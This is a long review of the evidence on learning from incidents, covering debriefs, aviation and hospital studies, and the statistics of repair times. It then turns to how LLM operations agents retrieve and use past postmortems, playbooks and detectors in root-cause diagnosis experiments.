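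Patents and trials are only indirect signs of what a company cares about. A company that has just lost a profitable drug might file fewer patents because it has less money, whatever it thinks about safety. Still, the researchers give plausible reasons for forgetting, including staff turnover, reorganisations, new executives, impatient investors, and long quiet periods that make people complacent.

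Written records can help with only some of these. The chemical safety expert Trevor Kletz wrote that "Organizations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on." ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European association of safety specialists, quotes him but qualifies his claim, because organisations can also store what they learn in equipment, design rules, procedures and databases. A good archive of postmortems should therefore help when the engineer who remembers an outage has left. It would have done little for the drug companies, which had become less willing to act on their files, though they presumably still had them.

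### Debriefs and after-action reviews

The best evidence for reviews comes from much smaller groups. In a debrief, which the US Army calls an after-action review, people review something they have just done and decide what to do differently. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 31 studies of debriefs, covering 46 separate samples and 2,136 people. Each study measured performance before and after the debrief, and compared it with either a control group or the same people's earlier results.

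Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, so a typical person or team with a debrief did better than about three-quarters of those without one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli put the improvement at roughly 20 to 25 per cent. The improvement was similar for teams and individuals, in simulations and real work, and in medicine and other fields. Debriefs seemed to work better when they had a facilitator and a clear structure, and when they focused on what the researchers later measured, for example when a team discussed its teamwork and was then assessed as a team.

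A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies and found a somewhat larger average effect, of 0.79 standard deviations. A research summary from the Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates the quality of the first meta-analysis as modest, because it mixed randomised and non-randomised trials whose results varied widely. It rates the second lower still. Keiser and Arthur did not analyse how much the studies' results varied, and their checks for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish successes) had mixed results. Some of the performance measures in the first meta-analysis were also self-ratings, and people may well rate themselves generously just after a helpful discussion.

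These results apply only to people who took part in a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted something as a debrief only if the participants worked things out for themselves, aimed to improve rather than to judge anyone, and discussed specific events using more than one source of information. They excluded cases in which a coach simply told someone how to improve or a person reflected alone in a diary. By this definition, an engineer who joins an incident review may be having a debrief, but a colleague who later reads the postmortem is not, and neither is an operations agent that retrieves it.

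The average of 0.67 therefore doesn't measure how useful the document is. The document could be very useful, or nearly all of the benefit could come from the discussion. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who attended a review with people who only read what it produced, and the meta-analyses did not make that comparison.

### Why reviews often change little

Results from hospitals are discouraging. Bennett and Snyder cite fieldwork on nursing by Tucker and Edmondson, who found that hospitals were not learning from the routine failures their staff ran into every day, such as broken processes, which nobody formally investigates. Root cause analysis, which hospitals usually use to investigate serious events, also has a weak record. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 of these analyses from eight years at a large academic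 medical centre. The most common remedies were training, changes of process and reminders about existing policy, and several types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses. The study had no similar hospital without root cause analysis for comparison, so things might have been worse without it.

Blame is part of the explanation. When Edmondson asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame, they usually said 2 to 5 per cent, but they said 70 to 90 per cent were treated as blameworthy. These figures are guesses, but the gap is so large that the second would still be higher even if both were very rough.

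People also report some kinds of mistake less readily than others. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* describes a study of 2,208 voluntary reports by pilots at a European airline, filed between 2002 and 2019 and classified as pilot error. After removing duplicates and unsuitable cases, the researchers coded 1,744 reports by the pilot's mistake and the conditions behind it. They concluded that the airline was missing chances to learn, especially from incidents involving poor decisions by pilots. Confidential reports contained more about the underlying conditions than ordinary ones. All the data came from one airline, and nobody can count the incidents that pilots never reported. But pilots would plausibly rather admit to a slip with a switch than to bad judgement, and engineers may well be just as reluctant to report a hasty release.

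ESReDA's guide describes further obstacles that can prevent learning even when a report is honest and complete. Investigators may stop at the direct cause, such as an operator who skipped a step, and never ask why skipping it had become normal. The guide suggests checking whether the recommendations are aimed mostly at operators, who have little power, or at managers, who could change the organisation. Staff can also come to see the incident database as a "cemetery for reports".

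People are especially reluctant to learn from somebody else's failure. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had precursors at a Swiss plant in 1974 and at another American plant in 1977. In 2011 hydrogen exploded at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, although many American and European plants had for years been equipped with devices that turn hydrogen back into water before it can explode. ESReDA attributes such failures to learn from others partly to a feeling of "that couldn't happen to us", and partly to the more reasonable difficulty that lessons often depend on the place where people learned them.

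In Swedish railways, almost one in five of the accident investigation board's recommendations led to no action, according to research by Cedergren that ESReDA cites. Some went to an organisation that felt it had no authority to carry them out, and others were too vague to act on. When a recommendation does lead to action, someone still has to check whether the action worked. ESReDA says this can be awkward for managers, because a poor result reflects badly on whoever approved the action.

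### Repair times in software

Software companies have produced much less evidence of this kind. The best-known figure comes from Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which claims that engineers with a playbook repair failures roughly three times as fast as engineers who improvise. The book presents this as Google's experience and gives no data, so readers can't tell which incidents Google compared or whether the playbooks covered the easier ones. They probably did to some extent, since it is hard to write a playbook for a failure nobody has seen.

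The claim is also about playbooks, not postmortems. If playbooks make repairs faster, that is a reason to turn postmortems into playbooks, but it does not show that engineers would save the same time by searching the postmortems themselves.

Google's figure refers to the average time to repair, which is close to the average time to resolution that many companies track. The VOID, a public database of software incident reports, has published several reports criticising this average as a measure of reliability or learning. Their main objection is that most incidents are short, so a few very long ones heavily affect the average. Suppose a company has nine incidents of half an hour each and one as long as Cloudflare's 2025 outage, which lasted 338 minutes. The average is 61 minutes, about twice the length of nine of the ten incidents. If the long outage had happened a month later, the company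 would have reported an average of 30 minutes and might have mistaken the lower figure for an improvement.

The average becomes steadier with more incidents, but not by enough to show a modest improvement reliably. Suppose a company has 50 incidents a year, and the standard deviation of their durations is one and a half times the average, which is plausible when a few incidents are very long. If the company gets 10 per cent faster at resolving all of them from one year to the next, there is still roughly a one in three chance that the annual average will rise. A threefold improvement would be hard to miss, but the gains from better postmortems are likely to be much smaller.

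The average can also rise because a company has learned. Suppose a team has ten 20-minute incidents a year, all from one recurring fault, and two unrelated four-hour outages, for an average of 57 minutes. If the team reads its postmortems and removes the recurring fault, only the long outages remain. The average rises to four hours, although total downtime falls from more than eleven hours to eight. Something similar may have happened in aviation. Haunschild and Sullivan found that the causes of accidents became more varied between 1983 and 1997, and they suggest as one possible explanation that the industry had already fixed the simple ones.

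A company that wants to know whether its reviews work would do better to count how many incidents share a cause with an earlier one and how many follow-up actions engineers completed, since these are what a postmortem is supposed to change. These numbers also have problems, because someone has to decide what counts as the same cause, and a team under pressure to show progress can classify a repeat as a new problem.

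### Did the reviews cause the improvement?

The evidence that reviews cause improvement is strongest for debriefs, because some trials randomly assigned people to have a debrief or not. Researchers cannot do the same with airline accidents. After a crash, the airline may review it thoroughly, but the regulator may also change the rules and the manufacturer may modify the aircraft, and any of these could lower the accident rate. Studies that count accidents without observing the reviews cannot separate these effects.

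Chance also makes reviews look more effective than they are. Organisations tend to review their work most intensively after an unusually bad period, and results usually return closer to normal afterwards whatever anyone does. Haunschild and Sullivan considered this explanation for their finding that single-cause errors became rarer after similar ones. They rejected it because chance should have had the same effect on accidents with several causes, but those showed no such decline.

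Bennett and Snyder suggest a better approach, which is to compare how organisations with different practices respond to failure. If companies that hold blameless reviews improve more after each outage than companies that do not, the reviews are more likely to be the cause. Even then, companies that choose to hold them probably differ in other ways, such as having more money or calmer managers.

It is also uncertain how far results from aviation or space carry over to software. Schulze, Barlow and Angus point out in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that most of the quantitative evidence for learning from failure comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. Software incidents are far more common than plane crashes, and their causes can be obscure, as when Cloudflare's engineers mistakenly suspected an attacker.

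Software incidents are frequent enough that a company could run its own experiment. It could choose at random which minor incidents get a full review, then count how often each kind recurs. The result would probably understate the benefit, since engineers will also apply what they learn in reviews to the unreviewed incidents.

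## How does an agent find and use a past postmortem?

Retrieval helps during an outage only if the software picks the few useful incidents out of a company's archive. It usually does this by comparing the text of the new incident with that of old ones. This finds incidents that looked similar but did not always have the same cause.

Researchers have mostly tested the method on incident reports, which engineers fill in while they handle an outage, rather than on finished postmortems. Postmortems would go through the same steps.

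### Preparing the documents

Incident documents are long and messy, so they need preparation well before an outage. In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) had some reports that individually exceeded the model's input limit of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They deleted pasted images and long stack traces, which list the functions a program was running when it failed. A smaller model, instructed to keep the symptoms, error codes and service name, then summarised each report in at most six sentences, and one report shrank from 864 tokens to 89.

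Another common way to handle long documents is to split them into chunks and search those. But a postmortem may describe the symptoms on its first page and the cause on its third, so a search for the symptoms can return a chunk that doesn't mention the cause. When Zhang and colleagues split their reports into chunks of 128 tokens, the model's answers got worse. Its answers scored about 22 per cent higher with short records that kept the title, summary and root cause together.

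Software can also store each part of a record in its own field. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes a system that stores the causes of past shipping accidents separately from the rest of each record. One test case was an explosion on a ship with a drunken crew. On its own, the model attributed the explosion to alcohol vapour, but it correctly identified propane when given records of similar accidents.

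### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The oldest way to search the prepared documents is by keyword, which fails when two people use different words for the same thing. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) gives the example of a log line reading "cannot allocate memory". A search for "oomkilled", the label Kubernetes gives a program it stops for using too much memory, will not find that line.

Most systems therefore use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A model is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings, even if they share few words. Zhang and colleagues used embeddings of 768 numbers. Wang and Birman (2025), in *Diagnosing and Resolving Cloud Platform Instability with Multi-modal RAG LLMs*, used 3,072 for each log extract. A person could not usually tell what any one of these numbers stands for.

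Embeddings also make the search fast. An earlier language model, BERT, had to process two sentences together to judge how similar they were, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million comparisons and 65 hours. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) changed the model to turn each sentence into an embedding once and then compared the embeddings, which cut the same search to about five seconds.

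The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity. For embeddings $a$ and $b$, each with $n$ numbers, it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i^2}}$$

If we picture each embedding as an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Zhang and colleagues instead measured the straight-line distance between the arrows' tips. If the software first scales every arrow to length 1, as it often does, both measures rank incidents in the same order.

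### A worked example

Suppose an online shop starts to report database timeouts, which means that its programs give up waiting for the database to answer. The cause, which nobody knows yet, is that a new release lowered the number of connections the shop may open to its database. The incident history contains two candidates:

- **Incident A** had the same timeouts, but a failing disk caused them.
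- **Incident B** had the same cause as the new outage, a lowered connection limit, but customers noticed it as slow logins.

Real embeddings are too long to work through by hand, so these invented ones have only four numbers, each with a plain meaning.

| | Timeouts | Slow logins | Disk faults | Connection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New outage | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
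| Incident B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The scores are

$$\cos(\text{new}, A) = \frac{4\cdot4 + 1\cdot0 + 0\cdot2 + 0\cdot0}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.87$$

$$\cos(\text{new}, B) = \frac{4\cdot1 + 1\cdot4 + 0\cdot0 + 0\cdot2}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{21}} \approx 0.42$$

Incident A ranks far above B, although only B would help. The alert describes only symptoms, so the new outage has a zero under "connection limit". The formula multiplies B's 2 in that column by this zero, so the one fact that makes B useful adds nothing to its score.

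*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a real pair like this from Microsoft's email service. Messages sat in a queue for a long time in both incidents, but the cause of one was an invalid setting entered by a customer, and the cause of the other was a network problem that had cut off the service that checks users' identities.

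The order can change if the agent inspects the database, sees that the shop has no free connections, and searches again using that finding. If the new query has the embedding (1, 0, 0, 4), A scores 0.22 and B scores 0.48. But by then the agent has done much of the diagnosis without help from the incident history.

Real embeddings are less tidy than this. A good one might place "timeouts" fairly close to "connection limit" because engineers often write about the two together. B would then do better in the first search.

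### Forming a better query

The simplest query is the title and description of the new incident. Chen and colleagues' system, RCACopilot, collects more information first. Engineers write a workflow for each type of alert, and when such an alert arrives, the workflow gathers the logs and measurements they would normally check by hand. In one incident, the alert reported only failed connections to a server. The workflow's output showed that a single process held 14,923 of the machine's 15,276 open UDP sockets, which programs use to exchange data over a network. The connections failed because the machine had run out of ports.

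An agent can also write its own queries. Roy, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, gave an agent a search tool that returned three past incidents at a time, so that it could search again with different words. It searched about twice per incident and found only four different past incidents on average. The descriptions it started from were often too short for it to write a second, different query.

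### Ranking the results and showing them to the model

Many systems adjust the similarity scores before they choose what to show the model. RCACopilot favours recent incidents, with the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+d}\,e^{-0.3t}$$

where $d$ is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings and $t$ is the number of days between the incidents. The score halves about every 2.3 days. Chen and colleagues had a good reason for this, since 94 per cent of the recurring incidents in their data came back within 20 days. But the Google incident that recurred after three years would have almost no chance of appearing in such a search.

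RCACopilot also takes its top five incidents from five different categories of cause, so that repeats of one fault do not fill the list. Airlines also seemed to benefit from variety in past errors, but here the aim is only to cover more of the possible causes.

Wang and Birman ranked past bug reports in two steps. A similarity search picked out a few hundred reports, and after some further filtering a language model chose the closest one. They tested this on 800 bug reports they had produced by deliberately causing faults. Raising the number of search results from 300 to 400 made them more likely to include the right report, but the system's overall accuracy fell, apparently because the model had too many reports to choose from.

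The software then assembles the model's input. Zhang and colleagues started with an instruction to find the root cause, then listed the past incidents, each with its title, summary and cause, and put the new incident last. Chen and colleagues set the task as a multiple-choice question, in which the model had to pick the past incident with the same cause or answer "Unseen incident".

That last option matters because a similarity search always returns something. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) searched a store of agent-written playbooks using incidents that none of the playbooks applied to. The search still returned its five closest matches every time.

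An operations agent can treat a past incident as a hypothesis about the current one and test it, whereas a model without tools can judge the past incident only by its text. Roy and colleagues' agent wrote down its reasoning, used a tool and read the result, repeating this for up to 20 rounds. An agent with incident A in its input could check the disk, find it healthy and reject the hypothesis. The bad match would then delay the diagnosis by a few minutes, as long as the agent did reject it.

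### Alternatives to similarity search

A model can choose the past incidents itself by reading a short summary of each one and opening those that seem relevant. It can also consider details that a similarity score doesn't reflect, such as a note that engineers have since replaced the disk that failed in incident A. But this is slow, and it gets slower as the incident history grows. When Li and colleagues had a model choose among playbooks this way while also inspecting the live system, it typically took about eight minutes.

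Another approach is to store incidents in a graph that links related ones. Suppose a third incident, C, had both the timeouts and the lowered connection limit, and engineers had linked it to B because the two shared a cause. A search for timeouts could find C, and the agent could then follow the link to B and its repair. The links are only as reliable as the investigations that established the shared causes.

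A graph can also represent the system itself. In *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026), an agent searches a graph of the system's parts for the cause of a fault. Each part has notes attached. The researchers planted misleading notes, including one about a memory leak that engineers had fixed two months earlier. Old incidents can therefore also distract an agent that searches a graph.

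The third alternative is to check the live system instead of comparing descriptions. After Li and colleagues' agent repairs a fault, it writes a short program, called a detector, that checks for the same condition. One detector looks for any service that refers to a configuration object that doesn't exist. When it finds one, it reports the names of the service and the missing object and points the agent to the right playbook. This took about eleven seconds and used no language model. In the worked example, a detector that compared the connection limit with the number of connections the shop needs would catch the new outage, whether customers saw timeouts or slow logins.

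A detector only catches conditions that a person or agent has already thought to check for. It can also raise false alarms, for instance if the missing configuration object was optional.

### Early tests at Microsoft

Three studies by researchers at Microsoft and several universities established much of this method. All three relied mainly on GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker than those in today's agents, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The studies still show which parts of retrieval made a difference.

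Chen and colleagues evaluated RCACopilot using 653 incidents from one year of Microsoft's email service. Engineers had given each incident a root-cause category, and the researchers held back a quarter of the incidents for testing. With five past incidents in its input, GPT-4 chose the right category about 77 per cent of the time (a micro-F1 score of 0.766). The macro-F1 score, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, was only 0.533, so the system did worse on rare faults.

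Without any past incidents, the first score fell to 0.026. The large apparent benefit of retrieval probably came partly from showing the model the team's labels. When a disk filled up, for example, RCACopilot suggested the category "I/O Bottleneck", which is a sensible description but not the engineers' label. A model that had never seen the labels would often be marked wrong in this way even if it had identified the fault correctly.

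The score also depended on the diagnostic data. It was 0.689 with the full data and 0.379 with the alert alone. Adding the alert to the full data lowered the score to 0.525, while summarising the data instead raised it to 0.766.

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 101,308 incidents from more than a thousand services. They put the oldest 98,308 in the searchable store and tested on the latest 1,000. GPT-4 had to write the root cause from an incident's title and summary, with no access to the live system. They used six automatic measures to compare its answers with the causes that engineers had recorded.

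With 20 past incidents in the input, scores were on average 50 per cent higher than with none. The researchers then varied the examples in three ways:

- **Number.** Most of the gain came from the first five examples. Going from five to ten added about 2 per cent, and going from ten to twenty added 0.2 per cent. When the researchers filled a larger version of the model's input with about 160 examples, scores were 10 per cent lower than with 20.
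- **Relevance.** The 20 most similar incidents gave scores 41 per cent higher than 20 random ones. Random incidents were only about 6 per cent better than none, so the model was mostly using what the examples said about the fault, not just copying their format.
- **Order.** It made almost no difference whether the most similar incident came first, last or in a random position.

The answers were still not very good. Engineers who had handled 28 of the incidents rated GPT-4's answers 2.47 out of 5 for correctness. They gave 1.72 to GPT-3, an older model that the researchers had retrained on past incidents.

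Some of the success was also close to copying. In the researchers' example, the search found an old incident with nearly the same title, and GPT-4 repeated its cause almost word for word. This works well for recurring faults, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles with completely new ones. About 19 per cent of incidents had a very close match in the store, and 11 per cent had nothing similar at all.

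The best number of examples seems to depend on the set-up. In *eARCO*, Goel, Magazine and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach with a newer model (GPT-4o), improved instructions and a store built from 180,000 incidents. GPT-4 marked the answers out of 5. The average score rose from 1.97 with no examples to 2.24 with five and 2.51 with ten, so the second five examples helped about as much as the first.

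In the third study, Roy and colleagues tested an agent that could decide when to search. The study drew on about 107,000 incidents and used 500 of them for testing. Two of the researchers checked a sample of about 100 answers by hand. The agent found the right cause in 35 per cent of these, compared with 39 per cent for each of two simpler systems that received ten past incidents at once.

By the researchers' count, though, the agent's rate of invented facts was only 4 per cent, compared with 12 and 40 per cent for the simpler systems. When it failed, it usually reported that it had too little evidence, which an engineer might well prefer to a confident wrong answer during an outage. The agent also solved four incidents that both other systems got wrong, because it rejected past incidents that were described in similar words but involved a different problem.

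Roy and colleagues then added the comments engineers had posted while working on the past incidents. They expected these to help, since the comments recorded how people had reached the answer, but found no significant gain. They suggest three reasons. Many comments gave the results of checks that the model had no tools to repeat. The new incident's description often left out the symptom that would have connected it to a useful comment. And many comments were routine, such as status updates.

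Postmortems could still help despite this result. The comments were working notes from the incident, and nobody had reviewed them to pick out the details that mattered, which is what postmortem writers do. The first reason also applies less to an agent that can run the checks itself.

The researchers tried such an agent with one Microsoft team, letting it query the team's databases and search 14 of its troubleshooting articles. It reliably recognised one kind of false alarm when a single article described all the steps. On harder incidents, which required information from several articles, it completed only one or two steps before reaching its 20-round limit. The articles were essential because they contained details such as database addresses and sample queries. Incident reports usually recorded what a check had found, but not how to run it.

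## Does incident history make agents better at diagnosis and repair?

Incident history can make an agent about twice as fast on recurring faults. Test results are mixed on whether it also makes agents more accurate, and some ways of supplying it have made agents perform much worse. Most of these tests used faults injected by researchers and agents' records of their own earlier work. Only one test used human-written records, and those were bug reports, not postmortems.

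### Two hundred incidents in a row

The agent that Li and colleagues built stores its experience as playbooks and detectors. Detectors are short programs that check for a known fault. The agent writes both just after a repair, while the details are still in its input. The playbook contains plain-language instructions for confirming and repairing the fault, along with scripts for inspecting the system. It refers to roles, such as the affected service, instead of actual names. The detector fills in the names, so the same playbook works when the fault occurs somewhere else.

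The agent still has to confirm the fault before it changes anything, and if the fault isn't there, it investigates from scratch. It stops only when every detector reports a healthy system. Some of those detectors test the application's general health, and a separate agent wrote them before any incident happened, so the repairing agent can't succeed by making the tests easier to pass.

Over time, the agent narrows detectors that raise false alarms and broadens those that miss faults. It never deletes a playbook for lack of use, because Li and colleagues expect a fault that appears once a year to be the hardest to solve from scratch. RCACopilot, by contrast, favours recent incidents.

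To test the design, the researchers turned a benchmark of 90 faults, such as wrong settings and failed dependencies, into templates with changeable details. They used the templates to generate a sequence of 200 incidents, each with one or more faults, in four open-source applications. The versions of the agent differed only in their memory. All of them faced the same sequence with the same tools and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

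One version of the agent had no memory. Two others kept a raw history. After each incident, the software stored the agent's trajectory (the full record of its steps, tool calls and observations) and the agent's short summary. In one of these versions, a similarity search retrieved the five incidents with the closest summaries. In the other, the agent read the summaries and chose which trajectories to open. The fourth version had playbooks and detectors.

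| Memory | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Raw history, similarity search | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Raw history, searched by the model | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| Playbooks and detectors | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

The agent with playbooks did best, but it beat the agent with no memory by only 2.7 points. In 200 incidents, chance could easily produce that gap or the 3.3-point drop with similarity search. The fall to 31.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

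Li and colleagues inspected the trajectories and found that the agent that searched its own history tended to stick with the explanation from an early record that looked relevant, even when later evidence supported a different one. It also sent helper agents to check old incidents, but they repeated each other's work, and the main agent often reread the records they had flagged. All of this took longer as the history grew.

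Similarity search did less harm, partly because the agent often ignored records that didn't fit the live system. But the search sometimes matched symptoms instead of causes, and its five results became less varied as near-identical records accumulated.

The raw history may also have become less reliable as it grew. The software added a record after every incident, apparently including those the agent got wrong. If an agent resolves only a third of its incidents, most of its records will soon describe failures. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, postmortems might be more reliable than the raw history, because engineers have usually established the cause by the time they write one.

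The clearest benefit of the playbooks was speed. At first, the agent with playbooks took about as long as the other three, but as the playbooks accumulated, its average time and token use fell below theirs. The agent with no memory did not get faster.

### Recurring and novel faults

A mixed sequence can't show which kinds of incident the memory helped with, so Li and colleagues ran a second test. They let the agent build up its memory on 50 incidents, then froze the memory and tested the agent on two new sets of 30. One set repeated faults from the first 50 with different services and settings, and the other contained only new kinds of fault.

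On recurring faults, the median time fell from 584 seconds without memory to 282 with it, and median token use fell from 5.4 million to 2.2 million. Memory did not raise the success rate; the agent fully resolved 18 of the 30 incidents (60 per cent) with memory and 19 (63.3 per cent) without. In four incidents, the agent with memory fell back on an open investigation and took about as long as an agent without memory.

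With or without memory, the agent resolved 17 of 30 incidents involving novel faults. Detectors suggested playbooks in nine of these incidents, all of them wrong, and the agent inspected and rejected them. Median token use was 17.7 per cent higher with memory, but the incidents took no longer. The agent still learned something about the system from the rejected suggestions, and it wrote more scripts, which run many checks at once. It wrote at least one in 83 per cent of incidents with memory, compared with 53 per cent without, apparently because its memory contained instructions and examples.

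The gain in speed therefore seems to come from the agent's memory of particular faults. If it came from the description the agent also keeps of the application's services and their dependencies, the agent should have handled novel faults faster too.

However, the test probably overstates how much the playbooks help. It measured the time until the agent declared an incident resolved, correctly or not, and the agent was at least partly wrong in 12 of the 30 recurring incidents. The recurring faults also came from the same templates as the originals, with new names and values. Playbooks leave those details out, so they still fit the new faults, but real faults may change in other ways when they recur.

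The sets are also too small to determine whether the success rate changed. With 30 incidents, the rate would have to change by at least 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Li and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to how they combined faults. With or without memory, the agent sometimes fixed only some of the faults in an incident, even when a detector had found a relevant playbook. Another possible reason is that the agent writes a playbook only after a repair, so its playbooks mostly describe faults it can already solve and only save it from working them out again. A postmortem might help more, because engineers may have found a cause that the agent would have missed. The system can import human-written runbooks, but these tests did not include any.

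### Finding the right playbook

The researchers injected the faults themselves, so they knew which playbooks applied to each incident. This let them test retrieval separately, and they compared three ways of searching the same playbooks at the start of each incident. In the table, precision is the share of retrieved playbooks that applied, and recall is the share of applicable playbooks that the method retrieved. The false-alarm column gives the share of novel incidents for which the method retrieved any playbook.

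| Method | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Median time | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 64 s | 62,000 |
| Search by the model | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 483 s | 148,000 |
| Detectors | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 11 s | 0 |

Only about one in twelve of the playbooks retrieved by similarity search applied to the incident. Playbooks are hard to find this way because they describe faults in general terms, while a new incident comes with specific error messages, so the two share few words. The agent also used tokens inspecting the system before it could write a query.

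Detectors were nearly as accurate as the model and about 45 times faster. But roughly half of the playbooks they retrieved did not apply, because many different faults cause the same symptoms. Li and colleagues rely on the agent to inspect the live system and tell these faults apart. So the detectors mainly shorten the list of possible causes, and the result still depends on how well the agent checks those causes.

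The model chose playbooks well, although it had done very badly with raw histories. This suggests that much of the trouble came from the records themselves, or from how the model used them afterwards, rather than from its ability to recognise a relevant one.

### Past runs and written procedures

Not all other models benefited from the same help. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) injected 754 faults of 57 types into two demonstration applications, an online shop with 11 services and a train-ticket system with 41. They recorded what each diagnostic tool returned during each fault, so different agents could investigate the same incident and choose their own checks, though they could not repair anything.

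For each root cause, the researchers put about half the incidents in a training set and kept the rest for testing. The incident history consisted of the training incidents that GPT-5 had diagnosed correctly. The agents received either three of GPT-5's past runs, chosen because the reported symptoms were similar, or a procedure that summarised the useful checks for a category of faults. This table gives the percentage of test incidents in which the agent named both the right component and the right type of fault.

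| Model | Shop: no history | Shop: past runs | Shop: procedure | Tickets: no history | Tickets: past runs | Tickets: procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76 | 83 | 82 | 63 | 55 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65 | 74 | 67 | 53 | 58 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70 | 79 | 63 | 58 | 54 | 59 |

In the shop, past runs raised all three models' scores by seven to nine points. The models weren't simply copying a better one, because GPT-5 scored 68 per cent on the shop across the whole benchmark, below DeepSeek (73) and Qwen (72). On the ticket system, past runs helped Gemini and hurt the other two. The written procedures also had mixed effects, raising Gemini's score on the ticket system by eight points but lowering Qwen's in the shop by seven.

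Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is choosing the right experience before anyone knows the cause of the new incident. A badly chosen past run may not include the check needed for that incident.

Gaps in the store may also explain part of the pattern. GPT-5 scored zero on the ticket system's hardest faults, which slow the system down without leaving an obvious trace. The store can therefore have contained few or no successful runs on those faults, and the agent would have received three runs about other faults instead. Without any history, DeepSeek diagnosed 22 per cent of these faults, Qwen 11 per cent and Gemini none, so the two models that past runs hurt were the only two whose scores on these faults could fall. Three models are too few to confirm this explanation, but a company could easily have the same problem, because incidents that nobody understood are the most likely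 to lack a useful postmortem.

### Learning from corrected mistakes

An agent may improve more if someone tells it the right answer after each incident, including those it got wrong. Huang, Lyu and colleagues built a root cause analysis (RCA) system that works this way, described in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026). The system is a harness, which is the instructions, tools and stored knowledge around a general agent such as Codex or Claude Code.

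After a diagnosis, the user marks it right or wrong and supplies the actual cause. The system then compares the correct and incorrect runs. It extracts recurring steps from the correct ones. It looks for the first step in the incorrect ones that led away from the true cause, and turns the correction into a rule. One such rule is that the number of database sessions is not enough on its own to identify a fault, because it varies with load.

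The system then tests every proposed change on a copy of itself. The change must improve either accuracy or cost on the incidents that prompted it, without making the other materially worse. It must also do no harm on a separate set of past incidents. The system rejected 37 per cent of the proposals.

Huang and colleagues tested this on two public collections of failures with recorded telemetry, using the earliest 80 per cent of each for learning and the latest 20 per cent as the test. Averaged over four models, the share of cases in which the agent's first answer was fully correct was:

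| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| General agent alone | 36.1% |
| General agent with three similar past runs | 38.4% |
| Harness without learning | 41.4% |
| Harness with learning | 59.0% |

The last two rows use the same harness and differ only in what the agent had learned. The gain from learning was 17.6 points on average and at least 13 for each model. Diagnosis used 106,000 tokens per case, about as many as the 112,000 used with the general agent alone.

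Raw past runs helped much less, even though all of them had reached the right answer. They raised the scores of the two weakest models, from 20.3 to 30.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 and from 26.8 to 34.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they lowered the scores of GPT-5.5, from 51.2 to 45.3 per cent, and GLM-5.2, from 46.2 to 43.4 per cent. An example may help a strong agent less than a weak one, yet harm it just as much if it is misleading.

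Learning without the tests made the agent less accurate than not learning. In a separate experiment, the agent worked through the training incidents in twelve groups and updated its knowledge after each group. By the last group, it was right 83 per cent of the time with tested lessons, 43 per cent with no learning, and 33 per cent with untested lessons. In one case, after missing several network faults, the agent proposed giving more weight to signs of network trouble. This helped with those incidents, but the agent then blamed the network for processor and memory faults that it had previously diagnosed correctly. A hasty lesson in a postmortem could presumably mislead an agent that relies on it in the same way.

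The feedback is a likely reason that accuracy rose here when success hardly moved for Li and colleagues. This agent received the true cause even when it had failed, so it could learn things it had not been able to work out, as it could from a good postmortem. The tasks also differed, since these agents only had to diagnose recorded failures and did not have to repair several faults at once in a running system.

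The benefit again seems to depend on faults recurring. One of the two collections consists of a few types of fault injected many times. Huang and colleagues found that most of the diagnoses the trained agent still got wrong involved a kind of fault it was encountering for the first time.

*OpsMem* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that also varied only the learning. Two versions of an agent diagnosed the same 120 incidents in order, one adding confirmed lessons to its long-term memory and the other keeping the memory it started with. The version that learned got nine more diagnoses exactly right, with gains of zero, three, one and five in consecutive groups of 30 incidents. The gain was fairly small and uneven, but it tended to grow with experience.

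### A bug tracker as incident history

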